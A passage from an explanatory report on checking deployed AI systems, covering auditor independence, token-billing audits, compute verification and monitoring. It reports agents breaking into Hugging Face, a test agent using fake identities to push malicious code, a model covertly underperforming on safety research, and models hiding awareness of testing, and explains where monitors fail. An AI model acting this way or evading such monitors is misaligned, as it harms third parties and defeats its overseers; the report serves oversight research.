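Under New York's law, the employer chooses the auditor and usually pays for the audit. An auditor known to be strict may lose customers. Employers can also shop around. Suppose three auditors each independently have a 50% chance of interpreting the data on a borderline hiring tool favourably. If the employer can try all three and publish the audit it likes best, its chance of a favourable audit is 87.5%.

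Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to prevent this, along with public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for research into other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The Comptroller's work in New York shows why such a body could help, since the city's department had accepted almost every audit it read.

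Auditors can depend on a company for more than money. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. In Gyges's account, METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's authority also comes from Anthropic, which can revoke it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a narrower standard,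 under which evaluators should have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its assessment. METR later said that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration, which is some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings. But the concern about authority remains, because Anthropic agreed to let METR share its main conclusions. The episode does not show what would happen if the two disagreed about something more damaging. Few people outside AI companies have the expertise for this work, and many of them know people inside, so a legal right to enter and to publish would do more for METR's independence than a stricter rule about friendships.

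### When the system changes

An audit describes a system at a particular time. If the benefits office certifies its system with 352 clean decisions and the supplier updates the model the next day, the certificate doesn't cover the new version. The result also stops applying if the regulations change, or if a factory closes and the office receives thousands of claims from people with redundancy pay, a kind of claim the sample hardly included.

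Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire automatically when one of those assumptions fails. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, at long intervals. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would check fast-changing parts of the system continuously. New York requires a new audit only once a year, however often the supplier updates the software.

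The benefits office could apply the same idea by recording the model version, the period and the types of claim beside each error rate. It could also audit 30 decisions a week rather than 350 once a year, though small weekly samples can detect only large changes quickly. If an update raised the error rate from 2% to 10%, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 30 would rise from 45% to about 96%. Because errors would also be common in samples at the old rate, the auditors would need two or three bad weeks in a row to be confident that something had changed.

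### What an audit can change

The office can correct some past decisions after an audit. If auditors find 67 wrong refusals among 100 grandparents' claims, the office can reopen the remaining 20 and look for similar refusals from earlier months, but families will already have gone without money. An audit mostly affects future decisions, and its effect depends on whether somebody has to act on the findings.

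Under New York's law, penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that broke one rule for 100 days could owe $150,000. But if it had a 1 in 17 chance of being caught, as the department's record suggests, the expected penalty would be about $9,000. An employer that published nothing might expect even less. Better inspection could therefore deter more violations without higher fines. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the software where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

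Penalties can also change behaviour in unintended ways. The coming charge on American states with high payment error rates gives them good reason to make fewer mistakes, but Chohlas-Wood reports that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the program instead. A state that did either could avoid the charge, and the auditors' sample would include none of the people who had lost their benefits.

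## What does metering reveal, and who can trust the meter?

Unlike an audit, which examines a few hundred of the benefits office's decisions closely, a meter covers every request the office sends to its AI system but records only how much the system did. Counting takes little work and runs continuously, so a meter can show a change within hours and enforce a limit automatically. Regulators hope to use similar counts to find out who is training powerful AI models. In both cases, the people who need the reading seldom run the meter, and whoever runs it may profit from a false reading.

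### Reading a bill for 45 million tokens

Suppose each of the office's drafts uses 3,000 tokens: 1,200 for the claim and instructions, 300 for the letter, and 1,500 for reasoning that the model writes before the letter. Many providers hide this reasoning but charge for it. The 10,000 drafts should then use 30 million tokens a month.

If a bill arrives for 45 million tokens, the number of requests helps narrow down what has changed. If there were 15,000 requests of the usual length, the office's software may be sending some claims twice, or another department may be using the office's account. If there were 10,000 requests of 4,500 tokens each, claimants may have sent longer documents, an update may have made the model reason for longer, or the provider may have overcounted.

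A bill for exactly 30 million tokens shows only that the office is within its budget. The system can use the same number of tokens to misread a payslip as to read it correctly, so all 10,000 drafts could be wrong.

| Quantity | Who usually counts it | What an unexpected rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Customer and provider | Repeated attempts or unauthorised use |
| Input and visible output tokens | Provider, though the customer can estimate them | Longer documents or letters |
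| Hidden reasoning tokens | Provider only | Harder cases, a new model version or overcharging |
| Computing power | Data centre | A different kind of job, such as training a model |
| Energy | Data centre | More work, or less efficient work |

According to Ansari, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all give customers token counts for their requests, but none reports the energy each request used.

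Tokens are convenient for billing but measure work badly, because the count depends on the language and on the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. *Token-as-a-Utility* reports that the same content took 7.65 times as many tokens in Tamil as in English with the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3, but only 1.47 times as many with that of Google's Gemma 3. If the office allowed a fixed number of tokens per claim, a Tamil speaker's documents could reach the limit much sooner than an English speaker's.

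The work behind each token also depends on how many requests a chip serves at once. The chip reads the model's parameters from memory once to produce the next token for every request, so serving more requests means less reading per token. By one calculation in *Token-as-a-Utility*, an output token costs 22.5 times as much when a chip serves one request as when it serves 70.

The paper also proves that no meter can give each request a charge that adds up across requests, doesn't depend on other customers' traffic and exactly matches the cost. Serving 70 identical requests together costs less than serving them one at a time. If the charges don't depend on other traffic, their total is the same either way, so it can't match both costs.

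The paper proposes billing in a standard unit of work and then adjusting for how many requests shared the chip. In a simulation with five customers billed by plain token counts, the highest price a customer paid per unit of chip time was 7.36 times the lowest. Billing in the standard unit reduced this ratio to 2.39, and adding the adjustment reduced it to 1.06.

### What limits control

Rate limits usually apply per minute, quotas cover a longer period, and budgets cap spending. Ansari records that in May 2026 Anthropic limited customers on its lowest paid tier to 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. At 1,200 input tokens per draft, the office could produce 25 drafts a minute and finish the month's work in under seven hours. On the highest-numbered tier, which allowed up to 4,000 requests a minute, it could finish in two and a half minutes.

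The office may therefore want a much lower limit of its own, such as 500 drafts a day. If an update on Monday morning made the system refuse everyone, at most 500 wrong letters would go out before staff looked at the results on Tuesday. The limit would not make any draft more accurate, and it would delay claimants during a busy week.

Limits can also stop work that should continue. If the drafting system and the AI that checks its drafts share a budget, a rush of new claims could use it up before the checks have run. The office can avoid this by giving the checker its own budget and holding any letter the checker has not examined.

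A provider usually applies limits to an account, so someone with several accounts can exceed them. To enforce a limit on a person or company, the provider has to know who is behind each account.

### Charges for hidden reasoning

Providers hide a model's reasoning partly to stop competitors from using it to train their own models. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reports that this reasoning makes up more than 90% of the tokens in many leading models. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a run of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of reasoning puzzles that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772.

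Suppose the 45-million-token bill covers 10,000 requests. The office can estimate that the claims, instructions and letters account for 15 million tokens, but it has no way to check the other 30 million. A dishonest provider could report a false count, or add meaningless text to the reasoning and count that. CoIn is a method for detecting both through an independent auditor, without showing anyone the full reasoning. It has five steps:

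1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks. Using a program the auditor chooses, it converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A token's embedding and that of its block together form the token's fingerprint.
2. The provider calculates a hash of each fingerprint. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one remains. It gives this final hash to the auditor, which commits it to a particular set of tokens.
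3. A customer who doubts a bill picks some blocks at random, and some tokens within them. The provider supplies their fingerprints and the other hashes needed to recalculate the final one. For 1,500 tokens, that takes 11 hashes per token. If the result does not match, the provider has changed something.
4. Two small neural networks score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This step is meant to catch meaningless text, which would pass the hash check.
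5. If the scores are too low, the customer tries more blocks. If the response still fails when none are left, the auditor flags it, and the customer can ask the provider to justify the charge by revealing the reasoning.

Sun and colleagues tested this by adding fake tokens to the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning is public. When there were three fake tokens for every real one, the better version of CoIn caught 94.7% of inflated responses on average, and 84.3% for the hardest type of fake text. When the fake tokens amounted to 10%, it caught 40.1%. For the benefits office, 10% padding of the hidden reasoning would add 1.5 million tokens a month and raise the normal bill by 5%.

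The office could audit many responses to detect such padding, but honest responses sometimes fail the audit too. The relevance networks wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks and 17% of genuine token samples, partly because real reasoning includes dead ends. CoIn reduces false accusations by checking further blocks. Even so, the office should compare its provider's failure rate with the rate for honest responses before accusing the provider.

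Calculating the hashes takes the provider almost no computation. The audit reveals some information, since an AI could reconstruct the gist of sampled blocks, though not their wording. CoIn also needs the provider's cooperation. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an audit based only on the provider's evidence tests whether the provider's reports are consistent, and that confirming that billing is honest requires evidence the provider doesn't control.

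### Audits that need less from the provider

Even when text is visible, a provider can misreport its token count, because a tokeniser's vocabulary often allows several ways to split the same text. For example, a model might write "Morocco" as one token and the provider might bill it as three. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The auditor needs access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token.

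For each response, the auditor uses these probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write the same text. The difference between the reported count and this estimate is *E*. The auditor keeps a running score *M*, which starts at 1, and updates it after each response:

new *M* = old *M* × (1 + λ*E*)

λ determines how strongly each response affects the score. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero and *M* has no tendency to rise. The chance that *M* ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, which limits the risk of a false accusation if an auditor flags the provider at that point. If the provider overcounts, *M* tends to grow. In experiments, the test detected dishonest reporting within about 70 responses.

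An auditor can get the necessary probabilities for a model that anyone can download, but for a private model, the provider would have to grant access or a law would have to require it. The test also leaves out hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* addresses this by estimating how long the hidden reasoning should have been. Because the length of reasoning varies naturally, such an estimate is more likely to expose a doubled count than one inflated by 5%.

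*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested 15 commercial services from the outside and found behaviour consistent with inflated output in seven. This is a reason to investigate those services, but it doesn't prove they cheated, because poor training may also make a model wordy.

### Matching the bill to the calls

Many organisations buy AI through intermediaries. Their software might send requests to a broker, which chooses a provider to run the model. Even if the provider counts every token correctly, the broker could bill for one call twice and omit another, leaving a plausible total.

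*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) describes TokenProv, a system designed to prevent this. The office signs an authorisation that sets conditions, such as at most two calls per letter to a named model. Whenever one party passes a call to another, both sign a record of it. The provider then signs a receipt for the tokens used and the charge. An auditor recalculates the bill and matches receipts to accepted calls one to one, which exposes any duplicate or missing receipts.

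In tests on five small models, this added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request during service. Users would hardly notice the delay, because each request involved eight model calls, which took about 19 seconds in total on one of the models. The records took up about 140 kilobytes per request, or 1.4 gigabytes for 10,000 requests.

The auditor rejected all 1,600 false bills and accepted all 100 honest ones. A simpler system that checked only the signatures on individual records accepted the first false bill in each of 100 trials. A third system, which also matched receipts to calls, rejected all 1,600 false bills, so the matching seems to explain the rejections.

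A signed receipt proves who reported a count, but not that the count is right. TokenProv can require providers to back the count with secure hardware or a cryptographic proof. Du and colleagues timed proofs that covered the billing arithmetic and the link to the request, but not the model's own computation. When the proofs were left until an audit, the delay for an eight-call request fell from 1.2 seconds to under 0.01 seconds, although the total work stayed about the same. When the customer's software, the broker and the provider all agreed on a false record, the auditor accepted it in all 500 trials. Even a correct bill can include calls the office didn't need.

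*Token-as-a-Utility* describes two meters, one at the gateway and one inside the system that runs the model. Comparing their counts can expose lost records and software faults, but it offers little protection against a dishonest company that runs both meters. If the office ran the gateway, it would have its own count of requests and visible text, but it would still depend on the provider to count hidden reasoning.

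*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could also charge for a strong model and secretly run a weaker one. The token count could still be accurate. To rule this out, the office needs evidence of which model ran.

### What data-centre records show a regulator

A regulator usually cares more about who is using enough computing power to train a powerful model than about one customer's bill. Many AI developers rent that power from cloud companies, which already record who used their chips and how much. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes using these companies as intermediaries that keep records, verify customers' activities and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules.

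If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of capacity for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The benefits office's 30 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations on a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, less than a millionth as many.

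A large training run also occupies many chips together for weeks, while ordinary use consists of many small requests that rise and fall with demand. Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud companies could probably distinguish the two from billing information and basic data about their hardware, without reading customers' data. But the companies could not tell which texts a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Because some AI companies own their data centres, the proposal would apply the same duties to computing power a company supplies to itself.

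Existing thresholds apply to training. Ansari finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a since-revoked US executive order places any obligation on later use. Yet a model trained below a threshold can become more capable in use if its operator lets it reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem or work as an agent with tools. Training is also becoming more efficient, and Ansari estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, developers could in two years match a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today with about a ninth of the computing power, well below the EU's threshold.

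A threshold can still help a regulator decide which developers to look at first. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an international agreement could define the threshold by total operations or by processing speed. A speed threshold would identify installations that could break the rules, even if they had not yet done so.

### Checking a declared computation

Governments that agree to limit AI training will want to know whether the others are complying. Each could declare what its data centres are doing, and several methods can test these declarations. The benefits office could also use some of these methods to check which model it is paying for.

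| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | An approved program ran on protected hardware | Whether the output is right, and what other chips did |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated model produced this output from this input | Whether the output is right |
| Recomputation | Sampled jobs match their declarations | Jobs that nobody declared |
| Network taps | Which data entered and left a group of chips | What the chips did with the data |

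**Attestation** relies on a secret key, stored in the hardware, that the operator can't read. The hardware hashes the program it is running and uses the key to sign the hash along with a fresh random number from the verifier. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The verifier then compares the hash with the approved program's hash. This works only if the manufacturer built the hardware securely and nobody has extracted the key. Cloud companies already sell protected machines, but Ansari found that none of the four providers offered attestation through its ordinary model service.

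**A zero-knowledge proof** relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, much like the final hash in CoIn. With each output, it supplies a proof that this model produced the output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters. For the largest models, however, producing the proofs still takes far too much time and computing power for commercial use.

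**Recomputation** is closer to an ordinary audit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors rerun some declared jobs. As with the office's decisions, if 1% of declarations were false, a random sample of 300 would very probably expose at least one. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences, because rerunning an honestly declared job doesn't always give identical results. Where no method gave enough assurance, the treaty would require operators to switch the chips off and inspectors to verify that they stayed off.

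**Network taps** preserve evidence for such checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for parties that don't trust each other's processors. It records the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips, so inspectors could later rerun a declared job on the recorded input and check whether the output matches the recorded one.

A verifier can also measure electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a sensor on one AI chip's power supply recorded the current while the chip ran a small model. A statistical model trained on permitted work flagged readings that differed. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, after a median of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

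At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors could not investigate each one. The method also depends on a recording of the permitted work, and if the operator corrupts it, the sensor can miss training without showing any sign of a fault. Kimpson found that testing the sensor with known training exposes some of these failures but not all.

Inspectors can also visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible now, but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

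### Twenty mechanisms and a determined state

Ansari rates 20 ways to govern AI systems in use, including token counts, rate limits and attestation. Fifteen have commercial foundations in production, meaning at least one major provider already runs technology that a regulator could build on. These 15 may not be complete or independently checkable. For example, they include reports of a model's test results, for which readers have to take the developer's word.

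He then assesses how well each mechanism would work against someone trying to defeat it. The table shows how many he rates adequate against a dishonest user and against a dishonest deployer, by which he means the organisation that runs the model.

| Capability of the dishonest party | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
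| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Most of the mechanisms depend on the deployer's cooperation. A state that runs a model on its own machines controls the counters, filters and limits, so it can alter or omit them. Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate against such a state and three partly effective: attestation, rate limits, and cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools.

These are one author's judgements, not experimental results. A second person rated 7 of the 20 mechanisms for readiness, agreeing on five and being one step more cautious on two, but did not check the ratings in the table. The pattern is still plausible, because a meter is weak evidence against whoever controls it.

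The benefits office's supplier may be a capable company with a financial interest in the count, though the office doesn't need protection from a hostile state. Only two mechanisms, attestation and signed tool use, are rated adequate against a medium-capability deployer, and the office can't yet get attestation through an ordinary model service.

### How much must the verifier see?

Better evidence about how an AI system is used often means more information about its users. The office's requests contain details of people's income, health and families. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement would need.

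Deleting records protects claimants but destroys evidence. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to retain nothing. A claimant who appeals after two months could not rely on the provider's copy.

For billing, the conflict is fairly easy to avoid. An auditor can check most of a bill from each request's time, model version and token counts, without seeing names or payslips. The office can keep the documents for each decision in its own case files, where it needs them for appeals anyway.

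Governments face a harder version of this problem, because the same data centres may run military or intelligence work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, because the openness needed to prove compliance may also make a state less secure. One scheme they describe would install verification hardware in data centres and process the evidence in a separate centre that all sides had inspected. This centre would run its checks without exposing the states' secrets.

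Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

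## What can monitoring catch in time to stop it?

A daily limit on drafts stops the benefits office's system at the same number whether the letters are right or wrong. Monitoring involves watching the system while it runs, with the aim of stopping only the wrong letters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers don't understand well.

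### From a log entry to a blocked letter

In the benefits office, monitoring takes four steps:

1. The system logs each claim, the draft, the model version and the time.
2. A program gives each record a suspicion score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.
3. A caseworker opens the alert and decides whether the draft is wrong.
4. The caseworker blocks the letter or, if many drafts are wrong, a supervisor shuts the system down.

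AI companies use a similar chain to watch the agents that do some of their internal research. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how a separate AI model reads transcripts of the agents' work and flags suspicious activity. People then examine the flagged transcripts and choose a response. This monitoring happens offline, meaning after the agents have acted, so it can limit further harm but can't prevent the first harmful action.

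Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors on transcripts they wrote to include harmful actions. GovAI, a research organisation, objects that the published results give too little information about the whole process, from flagging a transcript to showing it to a person. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but later filters may discard some before a person sees them. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

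Suppose a monitor covers 80% of the agents' work and flags 90% of the harmful actions in it. If later filters pass on 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions that reach them, the whole system catches only 52% of all harmful actions. GovAI wants companies to publish figures for each of these steps, along with the delay between an attack and its detection. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well the company can oversee its agents' actions and intervene in them.

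### How many alerts are real?

Suppose the office's monitor flags 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. If 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, it flags 180 of them, along with 490 of the 9,800 correct ones. Of the 670 flagged decisions, 27% are wrong.

Now suppose a better drafting system makes only 10 errors. The same monitor flags nine of them and about 500 correct decisions, so about 9 of 509 alerts are right, or fewer than 2%. The monitor is as accurate as before, but caseworkers now open about 56 files for each error they find. In general, for an error rate *e*, a catch rate *c* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of alerts that are right is

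*ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

The office can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more errors. The table shows four possible settings when 200 decisions are wrong. It assumes that the scores of correct and wrong decisions follow two bell curves of equal width, and that a caseworker spends ten minutes on each alert.

| False alarm rate | Catch rate | Alerts | Errors missed | Hours of review |
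|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 2,156 | 4 | 359 |
| 5% | 90% | 670 | 20 | 112 |
| 1% | 73% | 243 | 55 | 41 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 97 | 113 | 16 |

Using the figures from the earlier example, catching an error before the letter goes out saves 590 minutes. Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% adds 71 hours of review but catches 35 more errors, which saves about 344 hours. Raising it to 20% adds another 248 hours of review and saves only about 157, so 5% is the best of these settings. If only 10 decisions are wrong, 1% is best, so the office should reconsider its threshold whenever the drafting system improves. These calculations assume that caseworkers recognise every real error the monitor flags, which is optimistic when fewer than one alert in fifty is real.

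A more informative signal would improve both rates. The office can look at totals across many decisions, at individual letters and actions, or at how the model arrived at them.

### Totals that reveal drift

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, often because the cases it receives no longer resemble those its developers tested. It may be too slight to notice in any one letter, so catching it is a job for the people who look across many cases, whom Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer.

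Suppose the benefits system handles 500 claims a day and normally refuses 20% of them, or about 100. If the office sets an alert at 127 refusals in a day, chance alone will cause a false alarm on about one ordinary day in 500. If an update raises the refusal rate to 30%, the alert will almost certainly go off on the first day.

A rise to 22% is much harder to see. The daily total would reach 127 only about one day in 25. The monthly total would be about 2,200 instead of 2,000. That difference is five times the standard deviation, so the office would notice it at the end of the month, after about 200 more claimants than usual had received refusals.

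The office could look for smaller problems by tracking each district and type of claim separately. But if it tracked 100 figures, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a false alarm each day, it would get a false alarm about once a week.

The refusal rate can also change when the system is making no more errors than before. After a factory closure, for example, the system may be right to refuse more people because of their redundancy pay. Someone has to read a sample of the files to find out whether the refusals are correct. The number of refusals can stay level while decisions get worse, if the system wrongly refuses 50 more people and wrongly pays 50 others.

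### Individual letters and actions

A monitor that examines each letter can flag individual claimants whose refusals look wrong. For example, it might flag any income figure that appears in neither the application nor the payslips. If the AI is an agent, the monitor can also examine its actions, such as which files it opened, where it sent data and whom it paid.

Records of an agent's actions are strong evidence of what it did, provided that it cannot alter them, but weaker evidence of whether it should have done it. A £400 payment to a claimant looks the same in the log whether the agent read the rules correctly or confused two people with the same surname. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, reports disagreement over whether monitoring actions will be enough to prevent harm.

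### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Suppose the benefits system writes in its reasoning that a claimant received £1,900 in March and therefore earns £1,900 a month. A monitor reading this could flag the assumption that March was typical, which doesn't appear in the finished letter because the letter gives only the monthly figure.

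*Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitoring a model's written reasoning worked better than monitoring its actions alone. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

Such a monitor might give enough warning to stop an agent, judging by one real case. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that the reasoning monitor it now uses was not running at the time, but would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). OpenAI was judging its own monitor in hindsight, after studying the incident. Even so, a day is ample time to stop an agent if someone responds to the alert.

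*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called this signal promising but possibly fragile, and there is now some evidence that it is weakening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Future models might reason entirely in internal numbers, with no text to read, though the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

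The benefits office has a more immediate problem if its provider hides the reasoning, because then only the provider can monitor it, and the provider may not know the benefit rules well enough to recognise a mistake.

### The model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small program, to detect a particular pattern in them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models' internals, found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and says its probes can detect it in real time. Each probe detects only the pattern it was trained on, so a probe for cheating would be little help in catching a misread payslip.

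A broader method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A closer reconstruction means the description carried more information about the activation.

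Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a plausible description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

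Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still be useful as a second monitor if they catch problems that the first one misses.

Some failures leave little for any of these monitors to find. OpenAI, for example, reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed a model's covert underperformance on safety research.

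### A letter tomorrow or a payment now

A monitor can prevent harm only if an output can be logged, flagged, reviewed and stopped before the harm occurs. Suppose the office holds each letter overnight and posts it at 4 p.m. the next day. At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor raises about 34 alerts a day, and a caseworker who starts at 8 a.m. can clear them in less than six hours, before the letters are posted. At a 20% rate, it raises about 108 alerts a day, which take 18 hours to clear. The office would then need three caseworkers, or some wrong letters would go out before anyone had opened their alerts.

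Suppose an agent pays emergency grants as soon as it approves them, one every ten seconds. An alert two seconds after a wrong payment is too late to prevent it, however accurate the monitor is. If an update has made every payment wrong and a supervisor takes ten minutes to investigate, about 60 more wrong payments go out before she orders a stop.

The stop itself also takes time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safeguard that can halt the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At that speed, the grants agent would make three or four payments after the supervisor's order, compared with 60 while she investigated. Halving her investigation time would therefore prevent far more payments than a faster stop.

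OpenAI leaves out the human step when a model in training reaches the internet. According to the same Japanese news report, training jobs have no internet connection and stop automatically if monitoring detects one. Automatic stopping suits this rule because a model in training should never be online, so a false alarm wastes only some computing time.

Automatic blocking would suit the grants agent less well. With a 5% false alarm rate, it would delay one in twenty correct payments, perhaps to people who need the money that day. The office could instead hold only large payments or those to a new bank account, and let the rest through. Holding every payment for approval would delay everyone and risk approval fatigue.

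### The malicious code that a volunteer refused

In July 2026, AISI tested how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

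In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project, then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned the maintainer that the code contained malware.

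The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A stop button that worked in 35 seconds would therefore have shortened the roughly three days of activity by less than an hour. Most of the delay came before the alert, because AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran.

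AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer had the power to refuse the change and did so. But neither the maintainer nor Demir worked for AISI or knew about the test, so AISI could not have planned on their help. One success is also poor evidence of how often maintainers catch such code. If each maintainer caught 90% of malicious changes, an agent that tried ten projects would still have a 65% chance of getting its code accepted by at least one.

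In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, Mitchell (2026) reports that security specialists have warned about approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. A second reviewer would help most by examining the code separately, as with the AI Act's two-person rule.

AISI is now tightening its control of internet access and introducing monitors that can flag or block unauthorised actions as they happen. A network rule that blocks access to a site works equally well at any hour and after any number of harmless requests. But it must still allow legitimate work, since AISI had opened internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

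### How long to keep the logs

People can investigate a problem only if the records still exist when they discover it. AISI could search all 122 runs because it had kept the transcripts, and it is now checking past tests for similar behaviour. In the benefits office, a small drift may take a month to appear, and an appeal may take longer. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would cover many of these cases but not a fault discovered after a year.

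Long retention also puts claimants' privacy at risk, because the longer the office keeps its logs, the more private details a thief or a curious employee could find.

The office can keep some records longer than others. Daily refusal totals contain no names, so it can keep them for years to detect drift, as long as the groups are too large to identify anyone. Keeping the model's reasoning is harder to justify because it may include guesses about a claimant that never reached the letter, such as that she has an undeclared partner. Monitoring the model's internal activity can produce similar information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of this activity could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the text only implied it.

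Logs also expose caseworkers, because a manager could use the record of which documents a caseworker opened to time her work in detail. The office can limit this by letting only auditors and appeal staff see individual records, and by logging each time they do.

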